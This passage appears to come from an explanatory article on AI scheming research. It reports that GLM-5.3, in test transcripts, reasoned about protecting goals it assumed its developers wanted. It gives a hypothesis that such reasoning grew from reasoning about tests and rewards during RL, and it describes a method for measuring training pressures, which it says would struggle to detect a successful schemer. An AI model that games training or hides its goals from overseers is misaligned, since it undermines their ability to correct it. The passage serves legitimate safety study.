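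The observation does not show that GLM-5.3 is a schemer. In the examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it assumed its developers wanted. The transcripts come from tests of a finished model, so they cannot show whether such reasoning changed the outcome of its training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, and they call for studying it during training.

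Such studies could replace some of the guesses about selection with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The method could show whether reward favours reasoning like GLM-5.3's, discourages it or has no effect on it. However, it works only for traits that researchers can detect, and a successful schemer would be hard to detect.
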